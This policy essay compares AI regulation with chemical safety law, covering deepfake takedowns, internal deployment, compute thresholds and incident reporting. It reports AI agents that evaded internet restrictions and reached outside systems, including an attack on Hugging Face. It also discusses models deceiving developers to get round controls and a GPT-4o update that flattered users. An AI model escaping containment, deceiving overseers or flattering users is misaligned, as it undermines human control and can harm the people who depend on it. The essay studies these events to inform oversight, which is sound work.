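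Fewer than half of those results were live deepfakes. Eight members, all women, appeared in sexual images that were still online. Twenty-two members, some of whom also fell into other categories, had their names or portraits on pages linking to a nudification app. Some search results may have pointed to images that never existed, because websites use politicians' names to attract visitors. The search would also have missed images posted without a name, so the true number of victims could be higher or lower than 50.

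Taking down a website can leave its search results in place. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June, but almost four months later Google still returned results from it for ten members. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a website once authorities have seized it. This would take less work than having each victim report each address, and nobody would have to judge individual pictures.

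The United States and Britain give platforms 48 hours to remove such images, while the EU has no fixed deadline. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines, but most of the sites in the study are small and many are outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues therefore also want duties for the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that such sites depend on. The company processing a site's card payments can usually be identified even when the site's owner is anonymous.

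A removal deadline limits only how long a picture stays online after a complaint. If a woman discovers a fake picture three days after someone posts it, reports it immediately, and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the picture stays online for five days. Even instant removal would leave it there for three. Those first days may matter most, because a popular post often gets many of its views early.

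Removing the picture is still worthwhile, because it can keep an employer from finding it a year later and spares the victim some of the fear that a new acquaintance has seen it. A ban on publication can also deter a classmate or former partner whom the police could easily identify, though it will deter an anonymous stranger abroad much less.

Speed matters even more for a fake video of a candidate released the evening before an election. A platform that took the full 48 hours American law allows for removing intimate images would take the video down after the polls had closed.

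## Harms that arise before or without a finished output

Lawmakers can write a rule about a fake video because it exists as a file before it does any harm. Other harms from AI are harder to cover with a rule about outputs. An AI model can do damage during training, before anyone outside the company has seen what it produces. An agent can break into a computer and leave nothing to inspect. A chatbot can give millions of answers that look harmless individually but together cause a serious problem.

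### Accidents inside AI companies

In September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Three weeks later, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes other controls, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

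Reaching a chatbot did no obvious harm. But an agent that can reach one website it was supposed to be cut off from may be able to reach others, as happened in July when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An output rule couldn't have helped in either case, because there was no product and no customer.

Other companies had similar accidents. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by the office of California congressman Ted Lieu. These two accidents began with human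 mistakes, whereas OpenAI's models had got past restrictions, so safety rules for training would have to deal with both problems.

Companies' internal models can also be more capable than any the public can use. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law that covered only released models would not yet apply to it.

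### Agents that act across many systems

An agent that works for hours has more chances to do something wrong than a chatbot that answers one question. If an agent takes an unauthorised action once in every 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one such action is about 0.1% in a ten-step task and 39% in a 5,000-step task.

OpenAI saw this problem when it let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that staff found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

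If an agent damages several organisations' systems, only the company running it can see all the damage, and only if it keeps a record of the agent's actions. Hacking law is a poor substitute for such records, because the main American statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and a company whose test goes wrong may not have intended any unauthorised access.

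A rule could instead require whoever runs an agent to limit its access to other systems, keep records and be able to stop it. The developer would have this duty during testing. After release, the developer would share it with the customer, who decides, for example, whether to give the agent the password to the company's bank account.

### Research exemptions in chemical law

Chemical law mostly doesn't regulate laboratories. TSCA's exemption for small research quantities covers only as much of a substance as is reasonably necessary for the research, with no fixed weight limit. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must tell the people handling the substance about any health risk it has reason to suspect.

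REACH exempts scientific research under controlled conditions if it uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate exemption for larger trials, such as a test run in a pilot factory. The company must notify ECHA, and then doesn't have to register the substance for five years, a period ECHA can extend. ECHA can attach conditions, such as allowing only the staff of named customers to handle the substance and requiring the company to collect whatever is left over.

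These exemptions are sensible for chemicals. A chemist may make hundreds of compounds and throw almost all of them away, so registering each one would cost far more than making it. A few grams in a laboratory also expose very few people.

Keeping quantities small gives much less protection with AI than with chemicals. One copy of a model with an internet connection can reach thousands of computers, and a company can run thousands of copies. Much of the use inside AI companies also isn't research. A model that writes a company's software every day is more like a factory machine than a laboratory sample.

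In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They write that governance of this practice "appears absent" for the most advanced systems. To find a template for governing it, they reviewed the rules for several dangerous industries, focusing on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. In these industries, companies had to assess risks, share safety information with selected people and limit who could use the dangerous material.

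Their recommendations for AI companies resemble the conditions that ECHA can attach to a large research trial. Before staff use a model, the company would test whether the model secretly pursues its own goals. Each person would get only the access they needed, and a board and a separate team would supervise the model's use. The company would give its test results to the relevant government agencies and prepare emergency plans with the government. Companies could choose whether to follow these recommendations unless a legislature made them law.

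The EU's AI Act also has research exemptions, but their exact scope is unclear. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models used only within the company that developed them.

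The answer depends partly on the word "sole". A model that also handles a company's job applications or writes code for its paid products isn't used only for research. A model used only to help design the next model is harder to classify, though it may be the most dangerous kind if the next model inherits its faults. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so the question can matter even for a model that is later released to the public.

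Treating these models as REACH treats pilot trials would be better than exempting them completely. A developer could run a short experiment in a sealed environment without paperwork. Once employees used a model for routine work, the developer would have to notify a regulator and accept conditions.

### Rules for the plant

Chemical law includes more than product rules. Some of the worst chemical accidents involved substances nobody was going to sell. On 10 July 1976, a reactor near the Italian town of Seveso overheated while making an ingredient for other products, and released a cloud containing dioxin, an unwanted by-product. Nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a gas used to make pesticide, leaked from a factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. A safety review of the finished pesticide would not have prevented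 the leak.

The European Community adopted its first Seveso Directive in 1982. The current version, from 2012, covers about 12,000 sites. Its requirements depend on how much of a dangerous substance may be present at one time. For chlorine, the lower threshold is 10 tonnes and the upper one is 25. A site above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Above the upper threshold, the operator must also prepare an emergency plan and write a safety report showing that it has identified and controlled the dangers. The authorities prepare an emergency plan for the area outside the site, and inspectors normally visit these sites every year.

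A company can't avoid the directive by keeping slightly less than the threshold amount of several substances, because the directive adds up the fractions of each threshold. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (60% of the lower threshold) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (50%) is covered because the total is 110%.

The United States has two overlapping rules. OSHA's 1992 process-safety standard protects workers at sites with large amounts of flammable liquids or gases, or of any of more than 130 listed chemicals. EPA's risk management rule protects people nearby by requiring companies to work out what the worst plausible release would do, list their accidents from the previous five years and plan for emergencies.

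Both require a company to review a change before making it. A 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England had shown why. The plant had removed a damaged reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

The number of accidents these rules prevent is hard to measure. EU countries report roughly 30 major accidents a year, or about one for every 400 covered sites. In the United States, EPA counted more than 1,500 accidents at covered sites in the ten years to 2013, with nearly 60 deaths, and just under 100 accidents a year from 2016 to 2020. The yearly count appears to have fallen by about a third, but companies report their own accidents, the number of covered sites also fell, and equipment improved for other reasons, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the rules.

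Lists of dangerous substances also leave gaps. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The business had filed a risk plan with EPA for its ammonia, but the plan didn't have to cover the ammonium nitrate because that wasn't on EPA's list.

### How far a model resembles a plant

Like the operator of a chemical plant, a company training a large model keeps something potentially dangerous in a known place, knows more about it than any inspector and can shut it down. The most useful rule to borrow from chemical safety law is probably the review of changes, because connecting a model to the internet or to a new tool can make a safe test dangerous. The accidents at Anthropic and Meta involved such a connection.

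Containing an AI model differs from containing a hazardous chemical in three ways. A leaking gas gets thinner as it spreads, so authorities can map the area at risk and plan for the people inside it, whereas harm from an AI company's model could reach any computer on the internet. A model trained to complete tasks may also find a way round a restriction that blocks one, so the company has to test its containment against something that can adapt. Finally, a model, unlike a chemical plant, can be stolen by copying a file.

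There is also much less experience with containing AI models than with containing chemicals. Engineers know roughly how often a certain type of valve fails because thousands of plants have used it for decades, but no such figures exist for AI containment.

The comparison holds best while a model stays on its developer's computers. After release, an open-weight model is more like a product, because its developer no longer controls where it runs. A commercial chatbot is in between, since the public uses it but the company can still change it or switch it off.

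### Laws on models and their developers

Several laws already apply to models or developers, and coverage under most of them depends on the amount of computation used in training. The EU sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Reporting of incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
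| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Supplying the model in the EU; the Commission uses 10^23 operations as a guide | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | No general duty |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Testing, reducing serious risks, protection against theft | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, assessments of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
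| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | A safety framework; yearly independent audits from 2028 | Required |

The EU's lower level of duty mostly concerns information. The upper level is closer to Seveso because developers must find and reduce dangers. A model above the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to belong in the upper level, and its developer can argue that it doesn't.

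Under the state laws, developers must explain how they manage risk but can choose their own methods. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) presents required disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This flexibility is useful, but a weak framework can still satisfy the law unless someone with access compares it with what the company does.

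SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. TSCA and REACH don't require anything similar for substances that never leave a small research laboratory.

Some AI companies already give outsiders access by agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, citing confidential information that could help competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee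 the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Chemical plant inspectors, by contrast, can enter without the company's invitation and return after an unfavorable report.

Lawmakers are moving towards requiring checks on AI developers. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. California has created a system for certifying AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Evaluators would make about seven visits before that registry is due, so Massachusetts would need another way to judge their competence until then.

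### When a company must report an escape

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law before asking for a stronger one, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

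The gap comes largely from how the law defines an incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone may fall outside both categories, and so may one that only reaches a chatbot.

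The Seveso Directive handles this better because it counts an accidental release of at least 5% of the upper threshold (1.25 tonnes for chlorine) as a major accident even if nobody is hurt. Even if the wind carried a leak of that size out to sea, it would still have to go into the European accident database, where other operators could learn from it. The American process-safety standard similarly requires companies to investigate events that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release.

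An AI law could treat any unauthorised access to an outside system as a reportable escape, even if it caused no damage. The regulator would receive more reports, but it would learn about weak containment before someone was hurt. New York's shorter deadline won't achieve this by itself, because a deadline applies only to events that the law counts as incidents.

### Compute thresholds and tonnage bands

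Compute thresholds, like REACH's tonnage bands, are attractive because an official can check the figure before anyone has run a safety test. Both also let lawmakers require more of bigger companies. REACH has four bands, while the EU's AI Act has thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations and California has a single threshold at 10^26.

A chemical's tonnage is a proxy for exposure, whereas training computation is a rough guide to hazard, because it indicates what a model may be able to do but not how many people use it. A model trained with 10^26 operations gets the same score whether it is kept isolated or serves a billion people. To measure exposure, a regulator would have to count the model's users or assess the number and reach of its agents.

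A tonne of solvent also stays equally toxic over time, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027, below California's threshold, and about 5.6 × 10^24 in 2029, below the EU's upper threshold. Legislators can allow for this. The Commission can change the EU figure without a new act of Parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

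REACH restrictions can apply to substances below one tonne, and the Commission can similarly add models below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk group, but someone has to discover the danger first.

### Which laws a smaller model escapes

A compute threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the models didn't fall below the threshold because only part of their training was counted.

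The table shows what three imaginary models would trigger.

| Operations used in training | EU basic duties | EU presumption of systemic risk | California's definition of a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition. Those between 10^25 and 10^26 would still come under the EU's stricter duties. Kaplan didn't give a figure for each model, so some may have been below 10^25, where only the basic duties would apply unless the Commission decided otherwise.

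California's SB 53 is more likely to cover a developer than any one of its models, because it applies to a company that has trained, or begun training, even one model above the threshold. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue released nine models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and a tenth trained with 2 × 10^26. The tenth model would bring the company under the law, and the company would have to publish a safety framework. But it would have to publish a report at release only for the tenth model. If it never trained that model, it would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the other nine were.

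Kaplan's word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above the line, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the largest ones were. A company of Anthropic's size would easily meet the revenue test. A rule based on research spending, like the $1 billion test Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would cover the company without anyone having to count operations.

A compute threshold is probably best used to identify companies, as in the combined approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. It would still miss a new developer that reached the same level as those companies with less computation. Commenters on backslashN's post saw this as a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a secret project would need fewer chips.

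### The case against model rules

Kaplan's figures support the main complaint about model rules, that they rely on poor proxies for danger. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, may be a better proxy. A lower loss generally means a stronger model, and a limit based on loss would account for more efficient training, which a compute threshold does not. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure.

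Loss also has serious weaknesses. It does not capture the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and use tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Under a limit based on loss, they would have counted as roughly equal, although the later model could do far more. Loss also depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so it is difficult to compare models from different companies. Kaplan adds that a loss limit would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

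Model rules can also burden companies whose models are harmless. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would set its threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for the leading models.

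The worry about small companies is reasonable. At the chip prices assumed earlier for biological models, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would take 0.04% of a $5 billion company's revenue and 20% of a $10 million company's. But Kaplan's disclosure weakens the other half of Sacks's argument. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold, and raising it to 10^26 would exempt them. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would protect start-ups without exempting large companies' powerful models.

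A third objection is that tests miss what happens later. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is good evidence for this, because the failures appeared only when staff used it. That experience also supports supervised internal use before release, much as a chemical company runs a pilot plant before a full-sized one. Even a long trial will miss some uses, because a few thousand engineers don't ask the same things as a lonely teenager or an accountant.

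### Harm spread over millions of answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 50 million health questions a week, and one answer in a million leads someone to put off seeing a doctor about a serious illness. That is 50 people a week, or 2,600 a year. An inspector who read 10,000 answers at random would have a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. Even then, the inspector would probably find nothing wrong with it, because the same advice might have been fine for almost anyone else.

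An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a real case of this kind. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. Although a single compliment from a chatbot is harmless, constant agreement can be dangerous for someone who is thinking of stopping their medication.

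Lead in petrol did harm in a similar way. Each car put only a little lead into the air, but together cars raised the level in almost every child's blood. The United States cut the lead allowed in each gallon, and between the late 1970s and 1991 the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. Removing lead from food cans and other products also helped. The limit on lead in petrol was an output rule, and it worked because every gallon contained the same harmful ingredient, which a laboratory could measure.

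A chatbot's answers share no such ingredient, only the model, so the developer has to change the model or the instructions it runs on, as OpenAI did. The developer is also best placed to find the harm, because it can give different versions to two randomly chosen groups of users and compare what happens. Outsiders usually can't tell who received which version.

A law could require the developers of very widely used chatbots to run such comparisons and let approved researchers see the results. The requirement should depend on the number of users, since a modest model with 200 million users could do more of this harm than a much more powerful one with 2,000. Privacy would limit what researchers could see, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Some of the harm would appear outside the chat, in a hospital's records or a school's results, where the developer can't see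 it either.
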